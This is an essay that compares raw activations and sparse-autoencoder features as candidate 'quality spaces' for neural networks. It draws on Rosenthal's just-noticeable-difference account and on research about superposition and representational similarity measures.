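# Sparse Dictionary Features and Raw Activations as a Neural Network's Quality Space

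## Quality spaces, activations and learned features

A quality space is a map of the qualities that a perceiver can sense, such as shades of red or pitches of sound. The more similar two qualities are, the closer together they lie. According to quality-space theory, a quality's position on the map makes it the quality it is. For example, a particular red is the quality that lies right beside a slightly more orange red, some way from pink, and a long way from green. The idea appears in the work of the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine, and two later philosophers, Austen Clark and David Rosenthal, developed it in detail for perception in humans and other animals.

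A neural network that recognises images responds to two shades of red with patterns of internal activity that usually resemble each other more than either resembles the pattern for green. If such a network had mental qualities, there are two candidates for the internal similarities that would determine them. One is the distance between the raw patterns of activity. The other is the distance between features, the simpler components into which a second, specially trained network can break those patterns down. The two distances can give different results about which inputs are alike, and in those cases they would imply different qualities for the network.

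We can ask this question without deciding whether networks are conscious, and an answer would not be evidence that they are. The two issues are easy to separate in Rosenthal's version of the theory, which holds that mental qualities can occur without consciousness. Rosenthal (2023) supports this claim in *Qualities and Consciousness* with an experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues, in which a colour patch that viewers did not consciously see still primed their response to a visible patch. The priming occurred when the two patches matched in surface colour, but not when they matched in spectral reflectance. Rosenthal concludes that the unseen patch produced a colour quality of which the viewers were unaware. Some philosophers deny that perception without consciousness is perception at all, so the example is disputed, but the quality space can be constructed without it.

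### Building the space one difference at a time

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, describes a procedure that can begin with any stimulus, such as a patch of red. The experimenter changes the patch by one just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest physical change that lets the perceiver tell the new patch from the old. The experimenter then continues outward from the new patch one JND at a time, varying the stimulus in each physical respect that yields a discriminable change. Eventually a change produces something the perceiver cannot see at all, which marks an edge of the quality space.

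So far this is a map of stimuli. Rosenthal argues that anyone who tells two stimuli apart must be in a different qualitative state for each, because stimuli that produced the same quality would be indistinguishable. A complete map of the stimuli a perceiver can discriminate is therefore also a map of the qualities that let the perceiver discriminate them, with each quality in its own place.

The map also supplies a measure of similarity. For Rosenthal the similarity of two qualities depends on how many JNDs lie between the corresponding stimuli. A natural way to make this exact is to draw the map as a graph, with a line joining every pair of barely discriminable neighbours, and to take the shortest route:

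$$d_{\text{JND}}(a,b) = \text{the smallest number of JND steps that lead from } a \text{ to } b.$$

If a red is 12 just-noticeable differences (JNDs) from an orange and 40 from a green (the figures are invented), the red is more similar to the orange. The physical size of each JND doesn't matter. Nineteenth-century psychophysicists looked for laws relating the size of a JND to the intensity of the stimulus, and critics of those laws sometimes conclude that there are no JNDs. Rosenthal needs only the perceiver's judgments that two stimuli differ, not such a law.

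Those verdicts are statistical. Experimenters count two stimuli as discriminable when the perceiver marks them as different on a set share of trials, sometimes 50 per cent and sometimes more. One sample can then be a JND from a second without the second being a JND from the first, as Nelson Goodman showed, and the sets of stimuli that a perceiver cannot tell apart can overlap. Rosenthal treats the asymmetries as ordinary irregularities of fine measurement, and to preserve the overlaps he represents each quality by a tiny region of the space instead of a point. Discrimination also varies between people and in one person from day to day, so a quality space belongs to one perceiver at one time.

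Rosenthal constructs a quality space locally. The perceiver's ability to tell a stimulus from its nearest neighbours fixes a quality, and long distances are sums of short ones. Rosenthal contrasts this with a holism in which a quality's similarity to every other quality in the space helps make it what it is. The difference matters for networks because two candidate spaces might agree about every pair of near neighbours and still place distant pairs differently. On Rosenthal's version, the small distances determine which placement is correct, so anyone who measures a large distance directly in the network has to check it against the sum of the small ones.

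### Judging similarity by introspection

Most recent builders of quality spaces have started from similarity judgements instead. Rosenthal's chief example is Clark (2000), *A Theory of Sentience*. In a line Rosenthal quotes, Clark wants a space defined by "the relations of qualitative similarity among the occupants", with no mention of stimuli. In practice, a person judges how alike two or three colour experiences are. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, then arranges points so that their distances fit the judgements.

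Rosenthal objects to this because an experimenter can show the same stimulus twice but can't ensure that the same quality occurs twice, and can check an introspective report only by going back to discrimination. In experiments from 1986 and 1995, people also matched colours more slowly and less accurately when they had to go by subjective appearance than when they had to match the properties of the object. Diana Raffman's work suggests that introspection misses some differences altogether. She showed people a row of patches whose wavelength increased by less than a conscious JND at each step. Whenever they judged two neighbouring patches the same, they adjusted a coloured disk to match the pair. According to Rosenthal, their settings rose roughly with the wavelengths, although they had just called each pair identical.

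Coarse judgements hold up better against these objections than fine ones. Rosenthal grants that orange is plainly more like red than like green, but he doubts that similarity is this clear in general, and asks whether red is more similar to turquoise or to forest green. Counting JNDs has a similar weakness, as Clark pointed out, because ten steps in one part of the space need not cover as much as ten steps in another. Rosenthal replies that the number of JNDs is the only measure of similarity, which answers the complaint partly by definition. The philosopher Holger Lyre has objected that pairwise discriminations cannot put experiences in order. That is true of a single verdict of "different", but a chain of them can establish an order because it shows which shades one has to pass through on the way from red to yellow.

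Building a whole quality space one JND at a time would be impractical. Rosenthal presents the method as an account of what a quality space is, and accepts multidimensional scaling as a practical shortcut. Multidimensional scaling represents dissimilarity as distance between points. A mathematical distance must be the same in both directions, and the distance between two points cannot be greater than the distance via a third. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break these rules. If he was right, no arrangement of points can reproduce the judgements exactly.

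The choice between discrimination and judgement matters more for networks than for people, because language models are fluent in judgements of similarity. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports that researchers collected such judgements from models in six perceptual domains and recovered the colour wheel and the pitch helix, a spiral on which notes an octave apart lie above one another. These models had learned largely from text. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that correctly states that red is more like pink than like blue to a person blind from birth who has learned the same fact. Both have information about how colours look to others, but their statements do not reveal how their own sensory states relate to one another. A network's quality space therefore has to come from how the network handles stimuli, so networks that process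 images or sound are clearer cases than models that have processed colours only as words.

### Dimensions and separate domains

Stimuli often vary in more than one way, so the space needs more than one dimension. Colour has three dimensions: hue (the position on the circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and brightness. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, point out that people can rate the similarity of two colours on each dimension separately. For example, a dark red and a bright red can have the same hue but lie far apart in the space because they differ in brightness.

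Fleming and Shea also infer that two items must share at least one dimension to be experienced as similar. Two patches can be alike in colour or size, but people may experience no relation of similarity between the colour of one and the size of the other. There would then be no fact about whether a particular red is closer to a particular green or to a particular width. Fleming and Shea call this an intuition that still needs experimental confirmation, for instance by measuring how consistent people's judgements are within and across categories. They also note that people can make some judgements across categories, such as matching sounds to shapes, even if they don't experience the items as similar.

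Rosenthal reaches a similar separation between the senses without relying on intuition. Two stimuli are a JND apart only if bringing them physically closer would make them indistinguishable. No such physical change turns a colour into a musical note, so no chain of JNDs connects sight to hearing, and the map splits into separate pieces, one family of spaces for each sense. Rosenthal also gives visible size, shape and location their own spaces, distinct from the corresponding spaces for touch. On the graph described above, the distance between two disconnected pieces is undefined. A formula that returns a number for every pair of inputs, as most distance formulas do, therefore makes more comparisons than the theory permits.

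Theorists also disagree about how much the rest of the quality space matters to a single quality. Fleming and Shea distinguish two versions of the quality-space hypothesis. In the modest version, a perceiver experiences only relations between qualities that actually occur, just as a thermometer shows one level of mercury from an ordered range without displaying the whole range. In the bolder version, the whole structure enters into each experience, just as the blue dot on a phone's map shows where its owner is in relation to everything else on the screen. The psychologist Hakwan Lau holds a view of the bolder kind. The difference matters when a method of analysis adds or removes regions of a network's space, because changing even a distant region, such as the one for sounds, can alter red in the bolder version but not in the modest one.

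### "Sparse and smooth"

Quality spaces entered the discussion of artificial intelligence mainly through HOT-4, one of fourteen "indicator properties" that Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew from scientific theories of consciousness in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that systems with more of these properties are better candidates for being conscious. HOT-4 is "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'". It comes from perceptual reality monitoring, the theory that a perception becomes conscious when a monitoring mechanism classifies it as a reliable sign of the world rather than as noise. The theory's proponents add that consciousness requires qualities, which they explain by quality-space theory, where two experiences are more similar the harder they are to tell apart. Butlin and colleagues do not claim that HOT-4 is necessary for consciousness.

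They call a code sparse if relatively few neurons represent each quality, and smooth if it is continuous and does not sort stimuli into absolute categories. These requirements are in tension, as a toy code for a row of 100 shades shows. Suppose each shade has its own neuron. The code is then as sparse as possible, but any two different shades are the same distance apart (√2), so scarlet is no closer to crimson than to blue. Now suppose each shade activates its own neuron and two neighbors on each side, five in all. Shades *k* places apart then share 5 − *k* active neurons, and the squared distance between their codes is 2*k*, up to *k* = 5. Beyond that, the shades share no active neurons and the distance stays constant. This code is both sparse and smooth, but it grades similarity only over short ranges. Measuring longer distances requires adding up steps, as in Rosenthal's construction.

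Butlin and colleagues think that artificial systems can meet the condition fairly easily. They write that all deep neural networks use smooth representation spaces, in which a continuous range of activity codes represents the range of possible inputs. This smoothness is thought to help explain why networks can handle new inputs. Sparseness takes some extra work, but familiar techniques can produce it, such as penalising high activity during training or using a normalising function in which large values suppress small ones.

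This holds for smoothness in a weak sense. A network can respond continuously to its input and still map all the reds to nearly one point and all the oranges to another, with a rapid change between them. It might then represent two reds that a person easily tells apart almost identically, and two neighbouring shades on either side of the boundary very differently. That is close to the coding by categories that the gloss on "smooth" rules out. Continuity follows from the architecture, but similarity in the right proportions depends on what the network has learned. Butlin and colleagues warn that their descriptions leave room for interpretation when someone applies them to a real system, as "smooth" does here. The word also doesn't have to mean continuous in the strict mathematical sense. Demin and colleagues allow a finite graph or a finite set of vectors, provided there is a consistent way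 to measure how similar its members are, and a map built from JNDs is such a structure.

### The two candidate spaces

A claim about a network's quality space has to specify more than a claim that the network has or lacks some property. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, explains that a mathematical space consists of a set of points together with relations or functions that connect them, such as a distance. The candidate quality spaces for a network differ in both parts, and four terms are enough to describe them.

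Activations come first. A network consists of layers of units, or artificial neurons, and for each input every unit in a layer outputs a number. The raw activations for an input *x* are the list of these numbers, **a**(*x*) = (*a*₁(*x*), …, *a*ₙ(*x*)). In the usual picture, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes, each unit supplies one axis of a space with *n* dimensions, and each input becomes a point in it. Demin and colleagues propose to measure the similarity of two stimuli by the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between their points:

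$$d_{\text{raw}}(x,y)=\lVert \mathbf{a}(x)-\mathbf{a}(y)\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i(x)-a_i(y)\bigr)^2}.$$

In a layer of two units, an input with activations (3, 1) is at a distance of 1 from an input with activations (3, 2) and 5 from one with activations (0, 5).

Two findings give some reason to take this candidate seriously. Fleming and Shea report that distances between patterns of brain activity track judgements of similarity for colour and shape. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that language models' activations for colour words correspond in structure to CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional scheme for colours, though the earlier caution about text applies to that result. But each layer of a network has its own distances, so treating raw activations as the quality space requires choosing a layer. In the visual cortex, researchers can decode which colour a person sees from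 both an early area, V1, and a later one, V4, but the distances between patterns follow the colour quality space only in V4. A layer can therefore contain information about a stimulus even if its geometry does not match the perceiver's similarities.

Straight-line distances can also differ from distances counted in JNDs. Suppose a layer arranges 60 equally spaced hues on a circle, with one JND between neighbours. Opposite hues are 30 JNDs apart along the circle, but the straight line between them is only about 19 times as long as the line between neighbours. Straight-line distance therefore ranks the other hues correctly by their distance from any given hue, but understates how much farther away the distant ones are.

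A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as redness, a vertical edge or the fact that a text is in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The activations for an input are then roughly a sum of such directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present:

$$\mathbf{a}(x)\approx\sum_{j} f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

The vector **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and the number *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the feature's strength in the input *x*. A direction can lie along a single neuron's axis or involve many neurons. Features matter to quality spaces because they offer a way to separate different kinds of similarity in a network. If some features concern hue and others concern size, one can compare two inputs in hue alone, which the overall distance between their activations does not allow.

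A layer uses superposition when it stores more features than it has neurons. At most *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Three directions spread evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, and unit vectors along any two of them have an inner product of −½. When one of the three features is fully present, a measurement along either of the other two directions therefore gives −½ instead of zero. The overlap is much smaller in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because very many directions can be nearly at right angles, and a network can tolerate the remaining interference as long as few features are present at once. The Gram matrix, the table of all these inner products, records how much the features overlap. A common symptom of superposition is the polysemantic neuron,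 which responds to several unrelated features. In a layer that uses superposition, the distance between two inputs' raw activations depends partly on how the feature directions are arranged, as well as on which features the inputs have.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to separate the features packed into a layer's activations. Researchers train it, after the main network is finished, to rebuild those activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit, called a latent, should stand for one feature. An active latent adds its decoder direction to the rebuilt vector. The decoder directions of all the latents make up the dictionary, which can have many times more directions than the layer has neurons. For each input, the SAE produces a sparse code, a long vector of latent activations that are almost all zero. The second candidate for the network's quality space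 derives similarity from these codes or from the relations between the active latents' decoder directions.

HOT-4 requires coding that is both sparse and smooth. Raw activations vary continuously with the input, but many neurons in an ordinary layer are active at once. SAE codes are sparse by construction, but nothing in the definition of an SAE guarantees that neighbouring shades will share latents. Without shared latents, the codes have the same problem as the 100 shades with a neuron each. A dictionary also depends on its makers' choices, including the number of latents and the random seed for training.

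### Five tests

Choosing between the two spaces requires criteria. Quality-space theorists supply four of the five below, some more firmly than others. The other, that the space should not depend on arbitrary choices of method, is added here.

1. *The space should match the network's discriminations.* This comes directly from Rosenthal. Inputs that the network can barely tell apart should be near neighbours in the space, and inputs that lie many such steps apart should be distant. "Tell apart" has to mean something in the network's behaviour, such as giving different responses after training to do so. A network without internal noise will often produce slightly different activations for any two different inputs, and if every such difference counted, there would be no smallest noticeable one.

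2. *Similarity should come in degrees.* HOT-4 contains this requirement under the name of smoothness, and it is also implicit in the counting of JNDs. A space in which scarlet and crimson are merely different, as red and blue are, has lost what the theory uses to identify them.

3. *Unrelated dimensions should stay separate.* The source is Fleming and Shea's shared-dimension requirement, with Rosenthal's separation of the senses as firmer support for the widest gaps. A space passes if it leaves the red of one patch and the width of another without a distance between them, or at least allows comparisons of colour that ignore size. A practical sign of success is that two shades stay about equally far apart when both patches double in width.

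4. *The space should survive arbitrary choices of method.* Psychophysicists can repeat a trial with the same stimulus and the same perceiver. An analyst of networks has more freedom: the choice of layer and of distance formula for raw activations, and for an SAE the size of the dictionary and the random starting point as well. The demand agrees in spirit with Rosenthal, who takes objectivity to be "maximum intersubjective reliability". He expects different perceivers to have different quality spaces. Two analyses of one and the same network have no such excuse, and if they yield different similarities for no reason beyond the analyst's settings, at least one of them has not found the network's quality space.

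5. *The network itself should use the structure.* For Rosenthal this is nearly automatic, since mental qualities are whatever enables the perceiver to discriminate. Demin and colleagues make it an explicit condition: the mere possibility of constructing a similarity space from a system's activity is not enough, and the system's central processing must have direct access to where a stimulus lies in the space. Fleming and Shea show that theories of consciousness differ over how much access is necessary. On some of them a later stage of processing has to reproduce the similarities, while on leaner ones the similarities among the original sensory patterns suffice. The least demanding reading is that the similarities make a difference to what the network goes on to do. A similarity that only an outside observer can compute, and that has no effect on the network's own processing, fails even on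 that reading.

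## How superposition distorts similarity between raw activations

The main objection to using raw activations as a network's quality space is superposition. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so two inputs can have similar activations without having similar features. How serious this is depends on how the network arranges the overlaps, and on whether an overlap is only a side effect of limited space or a sign that the two features are related.

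### Five features in two numbers

Researchers proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. To show that a network really can store more features than it has neurons, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Write **z** for the list of an input's *n* feature strengths, and *A* for the matrix whose columns are the *n* feature directions. (From here on *n* counts features, and *m* counts neurons.) Each toy network compressed **z** into *m* activations, **y** = *A***z**, and then tried to rebuild the original list:

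$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}=\text{ReLU}(A^{\mathsf T}A\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and **b** is a list of adjustable offsets. The product *A*ᵀ*A* is the Gram matrix of the feature directions, so before the offset and the ReLU, each feature's rebuilt strength is its true strength plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues call these contributions interference.

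When most features were active in most inputs, a network with five features and two activations stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When the five features were instead equally important and each active in 5 per cent of inputs, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Sparse features seldom interfere with each other, and a negative offset followed by the ReLU can reduce small interference to zero.

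In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and directions two places apart have a cosine of −0.81. An input with one feature therefore looks fairly similar to an input with a neighbouring feature and very unlike an input with either of the other two. Since the features were independent and equally common in the data, these differences in similarity come only from the packing.

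Real networks may not pack features this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats its geometric results as much less certain to generalise than superposition itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis. Layers do have room for superposition, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read the features linearly.

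### Shared features and overlapping directions

Suppose that a layer does mix its features linearly, so that inputs *i* and *j* have activations **y**ᵢ = *A***z**ᵢ and **y**ⱼ = *A***z**ⱼ. The inner product of the activations, which is the usual starting point for measuring similarity, is then

$$\langle \mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{y}_j\rangle=(A\mathbf{z}_i)^{\mathsf T}(A\mathbf{z}_j)=\mathbf{z}_i^{\mathsf T}G\,\mathbf{z}_j,\qquad G=A^{\mathsf T}A.$$

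If every feature direction has length 1, the diagonal entries of *G* are all 1, and the expression splits in two:

$$\mathbf{z}_i^{\mathsf T}G\,\mathbf{z}_j=\underbrace{\sum_k z_{ik}z_{jk}}_{\text{shared features}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k\neq l} z_{ik}z_{jl}\,\langle\mathbf{d}_k,\mathbf{d}_l\rangle}_{\text{overlapping directions}}.$$

The first sum counts the features that both inputs have. The second adds up the overlap between each feature of one input and every different feature of the other. Overlap affects straight-line distance too, because the squared distance between the activations is (**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ)ᵀ*G*(**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ). Raw activations give the same similarities as the features only if *G* is the identity matrix, with no overlap between different features.

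The effect appears even in a layer with two neurons and three features. Let features 1, 2 and 3 have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Stimulus P has only feature 1, stimulus Q has only feature 3, and stimulus R has features 1 and 2, with each feature present at strength 1. The activations for P, Q and R are then (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 1).

| Pair | Features in common | Cosine of features | Cosine of activations | Distance in features | Distance in activations |
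|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | feature 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P and Q | none | 0 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Q and R | none | 0 | 0.99 | 1.73 | 0.45 |

Raw activations reverse the order of the three distances between P, Q and R. P is closer to R than to Q in features but closer to Q in activations, and Q and R change from the farthest pair to the nearest. If feature 1 were redness, feature 2 stripes and feature 3 a low-pitched hum, raw activations would place a red patch nearer to the hum than to a red striped patch. This fails the test that unrelated dimensions should stay separate.

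The distortion comes from overlap between feature directions, and polysemantic neurons alone are not evidence of overlap. For example, if two features have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so *G* is the identity matrix and every distance is correct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore excludes such rotated codes from its definition of superposition, however polysemantic their neurons look.

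The example's layer is also unrealistically narrow. R's activations, (1, 1), are the same as those the layer would produce for an input with feature 2 at strength 0.25 and feature 3 at strength 1.25. No later layer could distinguish these two inputs, and quality-space theory gives no reason to separate stimuli that a perceiver cannot discriminate. A wider layer need not merge inputs like this. Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a network can compress sparse features into fewer neurons without losing information about them. In that case, distances between activations can mislead an analyst about features that the network still represents fully.

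### Two networks with identical features

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how superposition affects the standard ways of comparing networks. They imagined two networks that represent exactly the same features but mix them differently, with matrices *A*ₐ and *A*ᵦ, and asked how similar the networks would look to someone who had only their activations.

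They studied two closely related scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a table for each network, listing the similarity of every pair of stimuli, and then correlates the two tables. In their version the entries are inner products of activations. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the same two tables, *K*ₐ and *K*ᵦ, but first subtracts the average activation. If *H* is the matrix that performs the subtraction and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, then

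$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_aHK_bH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_aHK_aH)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_bHK_bH)}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the two tables match up to a change of scale. With many stimuli, Liu, Issa and colleagues proved, both scores approach the same quantity, the cosine between the two networks' Gram matrices:

$$\text{RSA}\approx\text{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

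The covariance of the two tables is an average, over pairs of stimuli, of **z**ᵢᵀ*G*ₐ**z**ⱼ times **z**ⱼᵀ*G*ᵦ**z**ᵢ. This product contains **z**ⱼ**z**ⱼᵀ, whose average is the identity matrix if the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Averaging over **z**ᵢ in the same way leaves Tr(*G*ₐ*G*ᵦ), which does not contain the features **z**. Two networks with the same features therefore get a high score only if they also arrange them in the same geometry.

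Liu, Issa and colleagues calculate the expected score when the two networks' matrices are random and independent. For *m* neurons and *n* features, it is close to *m*/(*m* + *n*), or about *m*/*n* when there are far fewer neurons than features. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the two networks would score about 0.09, even though they represent the same features.

Simulations agreed closely with the formula. Liu, Issa and colleagues generated 16,384 inputs from 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 active at once, and averaged over 200 pairs of random matrices for each setting. They measured layer width in units of *k* ln(*n*/*k*), where *k* is the number of active features and *n* is the total number, because in compressed sensing this is roughly the minimum width needed to recover the features. For *k* = 8, one unit is about 39 neurons. By the formula, two networks of that width would score only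 about 0.04, although perfect recovery of every feature becomes possible near that width.

Superposition can also put pairs of networks in the wrong order of similarity, which is a more serious problem than low scores. In a second set of simulations, each network had 1,000 features, and each pair shared 70 to 100 per cent of them. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features included a more heavily compressed network. For example, with 50 features active at a time, the formula gives a score of about 0.20 for networks of 450 and 150 neurons with identical features, and about 0.22 for two networks of 450 neurons that share 70 per cent of their features.

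These results rest on assumptions that real networks will only partly meet. The activations must be an exact linear mixture of the features, the inputs must be independent samples, and the features must have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with one another. Real features do occur together, as fur and ears do. Liu, Issa and colleagues expect the qualitative conclusion to hold despite such correlations but have not shown how much the numbers would change. The zero-mean assumption seems to matter less, since the predictions still held in simulations where feature strengths were never negative. Independence between the two matrices probably matters most for the size of the effect. Networks with similar architectures and training may arrange their features similarly, in which case their scores would fall less.

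Their results from trained networks are consistent with the theory, and sparse autoencoders restore much of the lost agreement. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) had earlier derived a similar drop in scores that match the neurons of two networks one to one.

### Distances inside one network

A quality space belongs to one perceiver, so a low score between two networks doesn't by itself show that either has unreliable distances. Two sets of distances can each have small errors in different places and agree less with each other than either does with the correct distances. In particular, the *m*/*n* result does not estimate how badly raw activations distort one network's similarities.

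The same theorem can supply such an estimate if one of the two "networks" is simply the list of features, with no overlap. Setting *G*ᵦ equal to the identity matrix gives a score for a network against its own features, and for a random matrix the result is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G)}{\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Tr}(G^2)}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n}}.$$

The score between a layer and its own features is the square root of the score between two networks. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 100,000 features would score about 0.01 against another such layer and about 0.1 against its own features.

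Even 0.1 overstates how distorted the distances are. In randomly generated data, nearly all pairs of inputs have almost no features in common, so their true similarities are close to zero and most of the remaining variation in the table comes from overlap. For any one pair, random overlaps of both signs largely cancel, and the error in the cosine is typically about 1/√*m*, or 0.03 with 1,000 neurons. If two inputs have 50 equally strong features each and share 25, their true cosine is 0.5, and the raw cosine will usually be within a few hundredths of it. One more shared feature would change the true cosine by only 0.02, so raw activations cannot reliably rank pairs that differ by so little.

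Random packing preserves short distances even better. The typical error in a squared distance is at most √(2/*m*) of that squared distance, or 4.5 per cent with 1,000 neurons, so the error shrinks as the difference between two shades does. This helps the case for raw activations on Rosenthal's version of the theory, in which the small steps determine the whole space.

The size of the overlaps in real models is at least compatible with this picture. If *n* unit vectors share a space of *m* dimensions, some pair must have an overlap of at least √((*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1))), positive or negative. This bound is ½ for three directions in a plane, and it approaches 1/√*m* for very many directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated each token, a word or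 piece of a word, as a feature, and took its direction from the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions. The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/*m*, as it would be for well-spread directions. Tokens are a crude stand-in for features such as redness, but the overlap of 0.8 between features 1 and 3 in the worked example is far larger than limited space would make unavoidable in a layer with thousands of neurons.

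A trained network's features aren't placed at random, though, and training can favor large overlaps that distort comparisons between inputs. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) points out that two features interfere within an input only when both are active. If they never occur together, their directions can overlap heavily without causing this interference. The overlap can still distort a comparison between two inputs, because the second sum in the formula above pairs a feature of one input with a feature of the other. For example, the overlap between features 1 and 3 makes P and Q look alike even if no single input contains both features.

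Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occurred together in their toy networks tended to share a dimension, usually with opposite directions. Different colours at one point in an image are mutually exclusive in this way. If two features have opposite directions, two inputs with one feature each are a distance of 2 apart in raw activations but √2 apart in features, so superposition can increase the distance between inputs as well as reduce it.

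There is a limit to how far inputs can be drawn together if the network is to keep its features recoverable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, formulate it as a condition on the matrix *A*. If no input has more than *k* active features, then for some fixed positive number γ,

$$\lVert A(\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j)\rVert\ge\gamma\,\lVert\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\rVert .$$

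The raw distance is never less than γ times the distance in features. If γ is 0.9, inputs with clearly different features cannot have nearly the same raw activations, but if γ is 0.2, their activations can be quite close, and the order of distances can change as drastically as it did for P, Q and R. This condition is an assumption of their theory, which gives no value of γ for any actual network.

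Comparisons across networks also hint that neighbour relations are more consistent than distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected standard similarity scores for their tendency to rise with network size. After the correction, networks still matched on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours, and most of the similarity in large-scale measures disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the emphasis on local structure. It reports that networks also match on the links that join a whole set of inputs together, and much less on distances at any scale. In both papers, networks match better on which inputs are neighbours than on distances. Liu, Issa and colleagues think superposition could explain the pattern Gröger and colleagues found, but they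 leave the mathematics for later work.

### Overlap as real similarity

So far the features have served as the standard and the overlap as an error. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) calls the effect of overlap "geometric contamination". A defender of raw activations can reject that standard. If crimson and scarlet are separate features with nearby directions, their overlap is a similarity that a quality space ought to contain. Replacing *G* with the identity matrix would discard that similarity, just as the code with one neuron per shade did.

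In a 2024 post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Jake Mendel makes the general case that the placement of a layer's feature directions has a structure of its own. Suppose someone has a perfect list of the layer's features and knows how strongly each is active for every input. They then build a copy of the layer with the same features active on the same inputs, but give the features new, randomly chosen directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Mendel argues that the copy holds less information than the original and would be less useful to the rest of the model, because it lacks that structure.

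His best evidence is that language models represent the days of the week as directions that lie on a circle in calendar order. If features overlapped only for lack of space, Monday would be no more likely to be beside Tuesday than beside Friday. Two-dimensional maps of large sets of features also show related features in groups. When researchers train larger dictionaries, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones whose directions reflect their related meanings.

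Mendel also imagines a space in which the distance between any two sentences equals the difference in their meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and about other boats. A clustering method would find "blue" and "boat", and these clusters would be real, but they would exist only because of the distances. If activations are like this, the raw distances are the quality space, and the features an SAE finds are a by-product of it. Mendel doesn't claim that they are, and he says in a footnote that the activation spaces of language models are not really semantic spaces.

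A later reviewer of the post noticed that the two sides disagree about less than it seems. The overlaps between every pair of features determine the whole arrangement, apart from a rotation that changes no distances. In the notation used here, the feature strengths and *G* together reproduce the raw similarities exactly. The two sides still disagree about which entries of *G* express similarity and which are there to save space.

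*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural from incidental interference. Features for marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because texts rarely discuss both, and their interference would be incidental. The paper illustrates structural interference with an imagined three-dimensional space that has features for rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. This arrangement is meaningful, but an SAE's list of the five features would omit it.

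But features can be arranged meaningfully without being close together. In the triangle of rock, paper and scissors, rock is √3 from paper but only √2 from heads, so raw distance places rock nearer to a side of a coin than to another move in the same game. The defence of raw activations works only where related features point in similar directions, as neighbouring days do on their circle. Where related features point away from one another, raw distance makes them look less alike than unrelated ones.

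Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found one reason networks give related features similar directions, which is that interference between correlated features can help. They took toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues used and trained them on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when "December" is present, its leak into "Christmas" supports the usually correct guess that "Christmas" is present too. The month features formed a circle, because each month occurs more often with the months beside it than with those half a year away. A linear decoder, with no ReLU to remove leaks, recovered the months almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98), although no two of their directions were at right angles.

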